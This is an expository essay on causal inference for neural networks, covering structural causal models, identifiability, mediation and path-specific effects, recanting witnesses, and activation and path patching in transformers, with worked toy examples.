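# Causal questions about neural networks that remain unanswerable even with full intervention access

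## Neural networks as causal models, and what it means for a question to have an answer

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of changing things, such as the effect of a drug on the length of an illness or of a tax on prices. Its central difficulty is that we can observe only one course of events for each patient or economy. If a patient took the drug, we can't learn from a later trial how that same illness would have gone without it.

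Artificial neural networks seem to escape this difficulty. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetical steps, and the intermediate numbers, called activations, are stored in a computer's memory. A researcher can read or overwrite any of them and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. This is routine in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. They add that the low-level causal facts about a model are, in an obvious sense, already known.

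Even so, researchers disagree about which component of a network causes a given behaviour, and how much it contributes. One more experiment would settle some of these disagreements, but others would remain after every possible experiment, for more than one reason. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary from causal inference, starting with the kind of model it uses.

### Structural causal models

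A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, some outside inputs, and a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and its outside input. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) describes the outside inputs, or exogenous variables, as external to the model, which does not cover how they arise. Each variable V has an equation V = f(parents of V, U), where U is its outside input. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its children gives the causal graph.

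Once the outside inputs U are fixed, the functions determine everything else, so any randomness in an SCM comes from a probability distribution over U. An intervention replaces one of the functions and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the function for a variable V with a constant v and is usually written do(V = v).

A neural network easily fits this definition. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations and Y is the output. X is the only exogenous variable. The network has no internal randomness, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. Setting one neuron in H₂ to zero is a hard intervention on that neuron.

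A neural network's causal graph comes with its program, whereas an epidemic's is a hypothesis that data may refute. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the computation graph as the full causal graph by definition. Experiments on single neurons will confirm this graph, but *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that such interventions reveal a causal link to all downstream neurons and so reproduce the architecture, which the researcher already had.

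### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream is a running sum of the initial encoding and the output of every layer so far.

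The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the position where the network must predict the next word. MLPs work on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

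Each transformer component adds to the residual stream without replacing its contents, so whatever was already in the stream also travels past the component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component therefore has a bypass. These bypasses cause much of the difficulty in attributing effects to single components.

In a transformer treated as an SCM, the activations are the variables and the layers, with their trained weights, are the functions. The prompt is an outside input, and so are the random numbers if the software samples each next token according to the scores. One prompt, together with any random numbers used in the run, is one unit, like one patient in a trial. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the variables, so a node of the graph can be a neuron, a head or an entire layer.

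### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

At the level of association, a researcher asks whether activations at a given layer correlate with refusal across a set of prompts. Recordings of ordinary runs are enough to answer this. A positive answer shows that an observer could predict refusals from that layer, but the later layers may not use that information.

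An interventional question is about what happens when a researcher changes something in the network, such as whether the network refuses more often when the researcher sets one layer's activations to a chosen value. The answer describes a population of prompts under the intervention, as a drug trial's results describe a population of patients.

A counterfactual question starts from something that has already happened. Suppose a network gave a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Would it have refused that prompt if one of its layers had held different values?

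In medicine the third level is much harder than the second because no experiment can both treat and not treat the same person (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012, *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*). Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual gets around this obstacle in three steps: inferring the outside inputs of the particular case from what happened (abduction), making the change (action), and computing the consequences with those inputs held fixed (prediction).

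Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping activations inside a network performs only the middle step, so such experiments give evidence at the second level. Their caution has some basis. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, annotated mostly by language models, they found that roughly half the claims could be read as saying more than their methods supported. But the argument seems too strong for a single run of a known network. Abduction requires the outside inputs, which are the recorded prompt and random numbers, and prediction requires the functions that make up the program. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, the third level depends on knowing the equations that generate each variable, or at least some of their properties. Anyone who has the network has those equations. The objection still holds when a run's random numbers are lost, or when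 the variable in question is a concept such as honesty rather than an activation that the program computes.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable when the stated evidence and assumptions fix its value uniquely. Under Shpitser and Pearl's definition, a query is identifiable in a class of models if the evidence that the true model generates is enough to compute it, whichever model in the class is the true one. To show that a query is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models in the class that agree on all the evidence but disagree on the query, because no analysis of that evidence can then recover the answer.

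*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives two models that show how this works. In both, X and a hidden disturbance U are drawn independently from the standard bell curve. In the first model, Y = sgn(X)·U, so Y equals U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. In the second, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y.

Since the bell curve is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of U does not change its distribution, so the two models produce identical data. They also give identical experimental results: when X is set to any nonzero value, Y follows the same bell curve in both. But if X was 1 and Y was 0.7, the first model implies that Y would have been −0.7 had X been −1, while the second implies 0.7. No amount of observation or randomised trials can determine which answer is correct.

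The researcher could tell the two models apart if they could also hold U at the value it had and run the case again with X = −1. This is impossible for a patient, because U stands for everything about that person that nobody measured. For a network, U is the prompt and a list of random numbers, so the researcher can hold it fixed.

Identifiability thus depends on the evidence as much as on the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher might propose a circuit, a subset of nodes meant to explain the behaviour, and test it by setting all the other nodes to zero. The circuits with A alone, B alone, and both nodes all pass. This test cannot distinguish them, and a preference for small circuits does not settle the choice between A and B,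 because the two are interchangeable.

Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 does help. The real network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0 because A has no influence in it. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 likewise rules out the explanation that uses only A, so the only candidate left is the explanation that uses both. In this case, a richer set of interventions made an unidentifiable question identifiable.

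### Unidentified and underspecified questions

Both of these questions had definite answers, but researchers lacked the evidence to find them. Such questions are unidentified. Many other questions about networks are underspecified, meaning they have no single answer until somebody supplies a further choice or a definition. One example is "How much does this attention head contribute to the output?" To measure a contribution, a researcher has to replace the head's activation with something and see how the output changes. The replacement could be zero, the head's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on some other prompt. Mueller and colleagues note that this choice significantly affects which components turn out to be influential. Each replacement yields an exact but different number, and no additional measurement will show which one is the contribution, because the question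 doesn't specify what to compare the head with.

One way to tell unidentified questions from underspecified ones is to imagine a person who knows every relevant fact about the network, its training and the world. This person could answer an unidentified question but would have to ask what the questioner meant by an underspecified one. The question may lack a baseline, a set of variables, a model of the noise, or a definition of "cause".

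More evidence or a defensible assumption can settle an unidentified question. An underspecified question needs a decision, and two researchers who decide differently have not contradicted each other. Usage of these terms varies in the literature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "underspecification" for cases where many explanations fit the same input and output data, which are unidentified questions in the sense used here.

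It is not always clear which defect a claim has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a component's measured effect is identifiable, because the researcher has specified both the model and the intervention, but that the claim that the component is the *locus* of a mechanism is not. Experiments may be able to settle the second claim once "locus" is precisely defined, but until then it is underspecified, however many experiments are run.

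### What full intervention access grants

Full intervention access means the following abilities:

- reading any activation in any run;
- overwriting any activation with any value, including values that no input would produce;
- editing a single connection, so that one receiving component gets a changed value while the others get the original;
- rerunning the same unit, with the same prompt and the same random numbers, as often as wanted and with a different edit each time.

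Anyone who can set a layer's inputs at will and read the result can also learn that layer's function point by point, even without looking at the weights. Computing time limits what researchers can do in practice, since a large network permits far more combinations of edits than anyone could run, but a quantity is still identifiable even if it would take a thousand years to compute.

This access does not cover the process that produced the prompt or the network's training history. Polite requests may tend to concern harmless topics because of how people write, but the activations don't show why a user wrote politely. Similarly, two training runs on different data could in principle end with exactly the same weights. Every experiment on the activations would then give the same results for both networks, even though different documents gave rise to a behaviour in each. This is the same argument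 as the two-model proof of non-identifiability. Questions about the prompt's origin or the training history still have definite answers, but the evidence has to come from outside the network.

The program also leaves out any choice of concepts, since none of its variables is labeled "honesty" or "the subject of the sentence". A researcher who wants to know what honesty causes must first choose which neurons, or which pattern across neurons, to count as honesty, and access to the activations does not determine that choice.

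### Activation patching

The standard experiment that uses this access is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. It needs two inputs. The clean input, written a, is the one whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain. The comparison input, written a′, supplies the baseline activations; many papers call it the corrupted input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". With the Colosseum prompt as the clean input, it runs like this:

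1. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen component, such as the MLP in a particular layer, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute from there, and see how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for each component of interest.

Inserting activations from the comparison run into the clean run is called noising, and it tests which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising is the reverse. The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt, inserts an activation saved from the Colosseum run, and sees which insertions bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

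Let a be the clean input and a′ the comparison input. Let M be the component, M(a) its activation on input a, and Y(a) the output on input a, measured for instance as the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Noising produces Y(a, M(a′)), the output when the network runs on the clean input with M held at its comparison value. Denoising produces Y(a′, M(a)). In both cases, every component downstream of M receives the replacement value. A variant called path patching confines the replacement to a chosen connection or path.

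### A toy network

Real transformers are too large for working through by hand. The following network has one input and three computed variables, and it is small enough to check on paper:

- x is the input, either 0 or 1
- r = x
- v = r
- y = 2r + v + 3·relu(r + v − 1)

The relu function, common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. When x is 1, r and v are both 1, the relu term contributes 3, and y is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. When x is 0, r and v are both 0, the relu receives −1 and returns 0, and y is 0.

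The graph has four arrows: x → r, r → v, r → y and v → y. The input x therefore reaches the output y by two routes, x → r → y and x → r → v → y. In a transformer, r corresponds to the residual stream, v to a component that takes its input from the stream, and y to the later layers, which receive both the component's output and the part of the stream that bypasses it.

There is no noise, so the value of x fully describes a unit. With full intervention access, a researcher can set v to any number regardless of r, and can also send one value of r to v and another to y. The second kind of edit matters for isolating the effect of x along one route, because r lies on both. To isolate that effect, r must behave as if x had changed on one of its outgoing arrows and as if x had stayed the same on the other. A variable in this position is called a recanting witness.

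## Why every possible experiment can fail to reveal a path's effect

The idea of a recanting witness comes from medical statistics, where researchers often know that a treatment works and want to find out how. A drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change the course of the disease. Statisticians call aspirin use a mediator because it lies on a path from the treatment to the outcome. They use mediation analysis to study questions like how much of the drug's effect would remain if it caused no headaches.

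Let A be the treatment, M the mediator and Y the outcome, with a for "treated" and a′ for "untreated". The headache question is about Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome of a patient who gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Subtracting Y(a′) from this outcome gives the pure direct effect (PDE), which Pearl (2001) calls the natural direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

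A trial can easily measure something similar, the controlled direct effect, by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin and assigning the drug at random, but this can differ from the pure direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The controlled effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero for this patient, but the pure direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment.

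Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome a treated patient would have if they took as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. No trial on one patient can produce it, because the researcher can learn M(a′) only by leaving that patient untreated. Randomising two groups does not help, because the untreated group shows how much aspirin untreated people take in general, not how much each treated patient would have taken. Y(a, M(a′)) is a cross-world counterfactual, which requires one unit to be under two incompatible settings of the same variable at once. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, allow a rare exception for valid cross-over trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn.

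### The mediation formula

Even so, the average of Y(a, M(a′)) over a population is sometimes within reach. Pearl's result, known as the mediation formula, is:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] · P(m | a′)

For each level of aspirin use, the researcher takes the average outcome of treated patients who used that much and weights it by the share of untreated patients who used that much. Both quantities can be estimated from ordinary data if treatment is randomly assigned and no hidden variable influences both aspirin use and recovery.

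The formula needs one more assumption. The average outcome at level m should cover only the patients who *would* take m if untreated. Nobody knows which treated patients these are, so the formula averages Y(a, m) over everyone instead. This is valid if Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), a condition called cross-world independence. In the example, it means that a patient's aspirin use without the drug does not help predict how the patient would do with the drug and a fixed dose of aspirin. Pearl also allows the condition to hold only among patients who are alike in some measured respect, such as age. The researcher then applies the formula within each group and averages the results.

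Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, stress that no study design can verify cross-world independence. Y(a, m) and M(a′) never occur in the same world, so neither experimental nor observational data can show how they depend on each other. Researchers often make this assumption without noticing. If they use a structural causal model in which M and Y have separate, independent outside inputs, cross-world independence follows because M(a′) depends only on M's input and Y(a, m) only on Y's.

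Some statisticians prefer models that include only independences an experiment could check in principle. Other models also include independences that no experiment could check, and the same causal graph can represent either kind. Robins and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "this is the true causal graph" has no truth value until someone specifies which kind of model the graph represents.

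### A failure that no experiment detects

Robins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which cross-world independence fails for ordinary reasons. Researchers select some people in a poor region for a randomised trial of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness (A = 1). The others can buy the drug from local shops (A = 0). M records whether a person received ivermectin, and Y records whether their sight was poor nine months later.

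When the drug kills larvae in the eye, some patients have an immune reaction that damages their sight. The trial therefore runs a clinic that offers immunosuppressants, which people outside the trial cannot get. People also differ in how readily they accept medical treatment, a hidden trait U. A fire destroyed the clinic's records, so the analyst has only A, M and Y.

Outside the trial, U influences who buys ivermectin but has no other effect on sight, because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, U influences who accepts the clinic's help, and therefore sight, but chance decides who gets ivermectin. U never influences both M and Y in the same setting. A four-arm trial that randomises both A and M will produce exactly the results that a model without hidden common causes predicts.

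In this example, the PDE is the effect of having a clinic available when people choose ivermectin as they would outside the trial. The quantity Y(a=1, M(a=0)) combines the choice a person would make under a=0 with their reaction to the clinic under a=1, and U influences both.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose half the people are willing to accept treatment and half are reluctant. Outside the trial, 80% of the willing and 20% of the reluctant buy ivermectin, so half of everyone buys it. Inside the trial, 10% of the willing and 50% of the reluctant have poor sight after getting the drug, which averages to 30%. Without the drug, the figure is 40% in both groups. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35. But 80% of the people who would buy the drug are willing, so the rate of poor sight among buyers is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. The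 correct answer is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.29.

Now suppose half of each group would buy the drug. Every experiment on A, M and Y would give the same results as before, but the correct answer would be 0.35. Robins and colleagues prove the general version in the same way, by shifting the two groups' rates of drug use in opposite directions so that the overall rate stays the same.

Without cross-world independence, the data still put limits on the answer. When M and Y are both yes-or-no variables, the probability that Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 lies between these two sums:

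- at least Σₘ max{0, P(m | a′) + P(Y=1 | a, m) − 1}
- at most Σₘ min{P(m | a′), P(Y=1 | a, m)}

Robins and colleagues call these bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds follow from the data. With the numbers above, they run from 0 to 0.7, which is too wide to be very useful.

### Path-specific effects and the AZT example

In the river blindness case, a hidden common cause prevents experiments from revealing the path's effect. Experiments cannot reveal some effects along paths even when there are no hidden common causes and cross-world independence holds throughout.

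Pearl defined the effect along a chosen set of paths by modifying the model. In the modified model, each variable's function takes the current values of parents whose arrows to it lie on the chosen paths. For all other parents, it takes the values they would have had under the reference treatment. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model. Pearl noted that some of these effects are not identifiable even in models without hidden common causes, and left open which ones.

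Avin, Shpitser and Pearl solved the problem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which patients take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

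Suppose researchers suspect that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. They might ask how patients on AZT would do if they used antibiotics as they would have without AZT, with everything else as it is under AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotic use, so the calculation must use its value with AZT for the direct effect and its value without AZT for the effect through antibiotics. This requires knowing the share of patients who would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it. A trial can measure how many people get pneumonia with AZT in one arm and without it in another, but it can't measure how many would have got it either way.

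Experiments can, however, answer the same question about painkillers. The only arrow out of headaches leads to painkillers, so holding painkillers at their no-AZT level has the same effect as holding headaches at theirs. Headaches then have to take only one value. Researchers can measure how common headaches are without AZT, measure survival under AZT with headaches present and absent, and combine the results.

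Avin and colleagues turn this contrast into a general test. A variable R, other than the treatment, is a recanting witness if

- a chosen path leads from the treatment to R,
- a chosen path leads on from R to the outcome, and
- another path from R to the outcome is not among the chosen ones.

The name compares R to a witness in court who changes their story. In the question about antibiotics, the witness is pneumonia.

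The theorem assumes that the researcher has the results of every possible experiment on the visible variables, singly and in combination. These results do not identify the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but they do if there is none and each hidden disturbance affects only one variable. They are enough in that case because all the splitting can move back to the arrows that leave the treatment. Every later variable then has a single value, and the probability breaks up into factors that separate experiments can measure.

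When there are hidden common causes, a path's effect can be unidentifiable even without a witness, as the river blindness case shows. Identifiability can also differ between a population and its subgroups. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives an example with hidden variables in which an effect is identifiable for the whole population but not among people who share a baseline characteristic.

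### Two models that agree on every experiment

Avin and colleagues prove the first half of their theorem by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment but differ in a path's effect. The graph is Z → R → V → Y with an extra arrow R → Y, the same shape as the toy network above. Z is the treatment and R is the witness.

The proof starts with only Z and R. In both models, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden disturbance U is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The models differ only in how Z and U determine R. In the table, R(0) is the value of R when Z is 0, and R(1) is its value when Z is 1.

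| U | First model: R(0) | First model: R(1) | Second model: R(0) | Second model: R(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, R equals 1 with probability 2/3 when Z is 0 and with probability 1/3 when Z is 1. Setting R has no effect on Z, because the arrow runs from Z to R. These are the only possible experiments on the two variables, and the models agree on all of them.

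The two models differ in what would happen to the same individual under both treatments. The probability that R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1 is 1/3 in the first model, where this happens whenever U is 1, and 0 in the second. A coupling specifies which random outcome in one scenario goes with which in another. The two models have identical probabilities within each scenario but different couplings between scenarios.

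The other two variables, V and Y, turn this into a difference in a path's effect. V is a copy of R. Y is 1 if V is 1, R is 1, or a fair coin comes up 1, and 0 otherwise. Both models use these same functions, so they still give the same results in every experiment.

When Z changes from 0 to 1 along Z → R → V → Y only, V receives R(1), while the direct arrow from R to Y carries R(0). In the first model, one of these two values is 1 in every row of the table, so Y is always 1. In the second model, both values are 0 when U is 3, and the coin then determines Y, so Y is 1 with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

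To get the path's effect, we subtract the probability that Y is 1 when Z is simply 0, which is 5/6 in both models. The effect is 1/6 on average in the first model and 0 for every individual in the second. So all possible experiments together cannot even establish whether the path changes anyone's outcome.

The proof depends on U being hidden. Avin and colleagues define outside inputs as variables that researchers can neither observe nor experiment on, and they attribute the failure to this restriction. A single reading of U could tell the models apart, because when U is 1 and Z is 0, R is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Rerunning each case with U held fixed would also work, as with the two bell-curve models above.

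Sending different values of R along its two arrows would not be enough without holding U fixed. It would show how Y responds to each combination of values, which experiments on R and V already show, but not how often the two values in each combination belong to the same case. Researchers can usually hold U fixed in a neural network, so the premise of the proof fails there.

Experiments can also fail to determine counterfactuals other than path effects. Shpitser and Pearl later developed algorithms that decide, for any counterfactual, whether the results of all experiments are enough to compute its probability. With only two treatment options, for example, experimental and observational data together show how treated people would have done, on average, without treatment. But even the results of all experiments are generally not enough to compute the probability that an individual would have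 one outcome if treated and another if untreated.

### Stronger assumptions and different questions

Some statisticians have responded to these results by adding assumptions strong enough to make the effect identifiable, and others have replaced the effect with a related quantity that experiments can measure.

**Linear models.** Avin and colleagues note that path effects are identifiable in linear models even when there is a witness. If Y is a weighted sum of R and V, its average depends only on the averages of R(0) and R(1), which separate trials can measure. Adding a term that multiplies R by V makes the result also depend on the average of R(0) × R(1), which is 0 in the first model above and 1/3 in the second. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect is still identifiable with such a product if the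 rest of the model is linear. This relies on the strong assumption that the treatment changes the witness by the same amount in everyone, or in everyone with the same background characteristics, so that R(0) determines R(1).

Robins and colleagues prefer to divide the treatment into separable components instead of controlling the mediator. Their example is smoking, which may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and that the other components of smoke do not affect blood pressure. The outcome for a person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes is then Y(a, M(a′)), a smoker's outcome with a non-smoker's blood pressure. Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can measure this outcome directly and check the mediation formula against the result. The same approach works for river blindness. Researchers could open a clinic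 to people outside the trial, as long as those people learn about it only after deciding whether to take ivermectin.

Testing a treatment's components separately can overcome hidden common causes, but not a recanting witness. Suppose smoking also changes a third variable L, which affects both blood pressure and the heart. If both nicotine and the other components act on L, nicotine-free cigarettes will generally give L a value it would not have in either an ordinary smoker or a non-smoker. If only one of them acts on L, a trial measures a well-defined effect, but not the effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure, because L is a recanting witness for that effect. The researcher gets a testable answer to a question about the treatment's components, which may be more useful for policy than the original question but is different from it.

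A third response is to replace the individual's own value of the witness with a random draw from the population along one of the arrows. Vanessa Didelez, Philip Dawid and Sara Geneletti proposed effects of this general kind in 2006. In 2023, Iván Díaz used them to split a total effect into separate paths, calling the random draw a "recanting twin". Experiments can identify these effects because the draw is independent, which determines its coupling with the individual's own value.

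In both models of the proof, the method replaces the value carried by the arrow from R to Y with a random draw from the distribution of R(0). The researcher then compares Y when V receives the individual's own R(1) with Y when V receives the individual's own R(0). The probability that Y is 1 is 8/9 with R(1) and 17/18 with R(0), so the recanting-twin effect is −1/18 in both models. The true path effect is +1/6 in the first model, so the recanting-twin effect has the wrong sign there, and the true path effect is 0 in the second model.

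Recanting-twin effects are still guaranteed to be zero if, for every individual, some arrow on the path transmits nothing, and to have the same direction as the true effects if the path pushes everyone's outcome the same way. The first model violates the second condition because changing Z raises R in some individuals and lowers it in others. In the second model, the path is intact but never visibly affects Y. When U is 2, changing Z changes V from 1 to 0, but R(0) = 1 on the direct arrow keeps Y at 1. The random draw that replaces R(0) is sometimes 0, and then the change in V does affect Y.

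Le and colleagues simulated how often such disagreements occur when individuals can respond in opposite directions. They compared four paths in several scenarios, with 320 parameter settings per scenario. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two kinds of effect ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. For the path through the witness alone, the two effects had opposite signs in 8.1% to 27.5% of settings. The rankings differed more often as the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values became more negative. This correlation, which cannot be estimated from any data, is −1 in the first model of the proof. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive limits on the gap between the two kinds of effect. Researchers can compute these limits from data and, in some applications, use them to show that the substitute is close.

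Sometimes researchers cannot measure the witness, for instance because of cost or privacy. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, use two measured proxies instead. In their graph, a treatment A affects a hidden witness M₁ and a later mediator M₂, M₁ also affects M₂, and all three affect the outcome Y. The first proxy must carry no information about M₂ or Y beyond what the witness, treatment and background characteristics provide. The second must carry no information about the treatment, M₂ or the first proxy beyond what the witness and background characteristics provide. Both proxies must also vary enough with the witness to stand in for it. If the witness has five categories, for example, each proxy needs at least five.

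The method recovers the effect along A → M₂ → Y. Experiments could already identify this effect with a measured witness, because M₁ keeps its reference value on every arrow. Wu and colleagues also require M₁ to be the same individual's value wherever it appears, rather than a fresh random draw as in the twin approach, and they still assume cross-world independence. The effect along A → M₁ → M₂ → Y remains unidentified, because M₁ would need its treated value on the arrow to M₂ and its untreated value on the arrow to Y.

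## Computing cross-world and path-specific effects inside a network

A researcher can hold the disturbance U fixed by saving the prompt and any random numbers used in a run, which is enough to tell apart the two models in the proof by Avin and colleagues.

Suppose the two models are programs, and a researcher has one of them without knowing which. The researcher runs a case with Z = 0, records R, restores the same random numbers, and runs the case again with Z = 1. The first program produces the pair (R(0), R(1)) = (0, 1) in a third of cases and (1, 0) in the rest. The second produces (1, 1), (1, 0), and (0, 0) in a third of cases each. A single (0, 1) therefore rules out the second program, and a single (1, 1) or (0, 0) rules out the first.

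Reruns thus reveal the coupling, which is the only difference between the two models. To get the path's effect, the researcher sends R(1) to V and R(0) to Y in each case, subtracts the ordinary output under Z = 0, and averages. The effect is 1/6 for the first program and 0 for the second. The researcher can do this by restoring U, without reading it.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) mention the possibility of such an exception in passing in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*. They remark that one might be able to construct the joint response of certain types of units to two conflicting treatments, and give the example of logic gates in a digital circuit. Neural networks run on hardware made of such gates.

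The case is even simpler when the network uses no random numbers. R(0) and R(1) are then two numbers saved from two runs, so there is no distribution to estimate.

### An algorithm for path effects

With a as the clean input and a′ as the comparison input, a researcher can compute the effect along a chosen set of connections as follows:

1. Run the network on a and on a′, and save every activation from both runs.
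2. Mark the connections that lie on the chosen paths.
3. Go through the components in the order in which the network computes them. On a marked connection, feed the component its parent's new value, starting from the clean input. On every other connection, feed it the value saved from the comparison run.
4. Read the output and subtract Y(a′).

The saved clean run provides the total effect. It also avoids some recomputation, because a component has its clean value whenever everything upstream of it is marked.

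In the toy network, r = x, v = r and y = 2r + v + 3·relu(r + v − 1). The clean input is 1 and the comparison input is 0, so the ordinary outputs are 6 and 0. For the path x → r → v → y, v receives r = 1 and becomes 1, while y receives r = 0 on the direct connection. The output is 0 + 1 + 3·relu(0) = 1. For the path x → r → y, v receives r = 0 and becomes 0, while y receives r = 1 on the direct connection. The output is 2 + 0 + 3·relu(0) = 2.

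Both calculations required the witness r to be 0 and 1 at once, which caused no difficulty. Anyone who repeats the calculations will get the same numbers.

A researcher can do this without editing individual connections. Geiger and colleagues call the procedure a recursive interchange intervention. "Interchange intervention" is their term for activation patching, and "recursive" means that the inserted value itself comes from a patched run. To isolate the path through v, the researcher runs the toy network on x = 0, overwrites r with 1, and saves the resulting v, which is 1. The researcher then starts a fresh run on x = 0 and overwrites only v with the saved value. The direct connection from r still carries 0, and the output is 1 as before.

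In a larger network, r might reach v by several routes, so Geiger and colleagues let the researcher freeze other components at their ordinary values while computing v. Only the intended route then carries the change. Simpler experiments freeze nothing, and their results include effects through every route from the sending component to the receiving one. Two papers can therefore report "path patching" between the same two components but measure different sets of paths.

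### Path patching and the unrolled graph

Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to measure how one attention head influences chosen later heads. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output in any computation graph. They describe the result as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

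The extension was needed because marking connections cannot pick out every set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a bypass:

- A = f₀(x) + x
- output = f₁(A) + A

The input reaches the output by four paths, since it can go through or around each of the two layers. Suppose a researcher wants to select only the path through both layers and the path around both. Together these two paths use every connection, so marking their connections would select all four paths.

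Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by unrolling the graph. Wherever several components use the same value, they copy the part of the network that produces it, so that each user has its own copy. They repeat this until every path starts from its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The researcher can now set each of the four copies to the clean input or the comparison input. If all four get the same input, the unrolled network computes exactly what the original does.

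For example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square it, with a clean input of 1 and a comparison input of 0. The clean output is 3² + 3 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 removes the path through both layers and gives (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4. Ordinary activation patching of f₀ would also remove its direct contribution to the output and give 2. Setting x₃ and x₀ to 1 and the other copies to 0 selects the pair of paths that marked connections could not select, and gives 2² + 0 + 1 = 5.

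In this last calculation, f₁ receives A = 2 and the output receives A = 1. Neither value occurs in an ordinary run, where A is 3 or 0. So a witness may have to take values that no saved activation contains, but the researcher can compute them because the functions are known.

Unrolling can make a network very large. A chain of L layers with one component and one bypass each has 2ᴸ paths. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP. A path can go through any one of the heads or around them all, and then through or around the MLP, which makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths in total, even without counting routes between token positions. Nobody can list the effects of all these paths, but a researcher can compute the effect of any one path in a fraction of a second.

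Most studies therefore test whether a short list of paths accounts for a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the clean input to the paths on the list and a different input to all the others, then measure how much the network's performance changes. They tried this on induction, in which a model predicts the next token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The accepted explanation was that a first-layer head records at each position which token came before it, and a second-layer head uses this record to find the right place to copy from.

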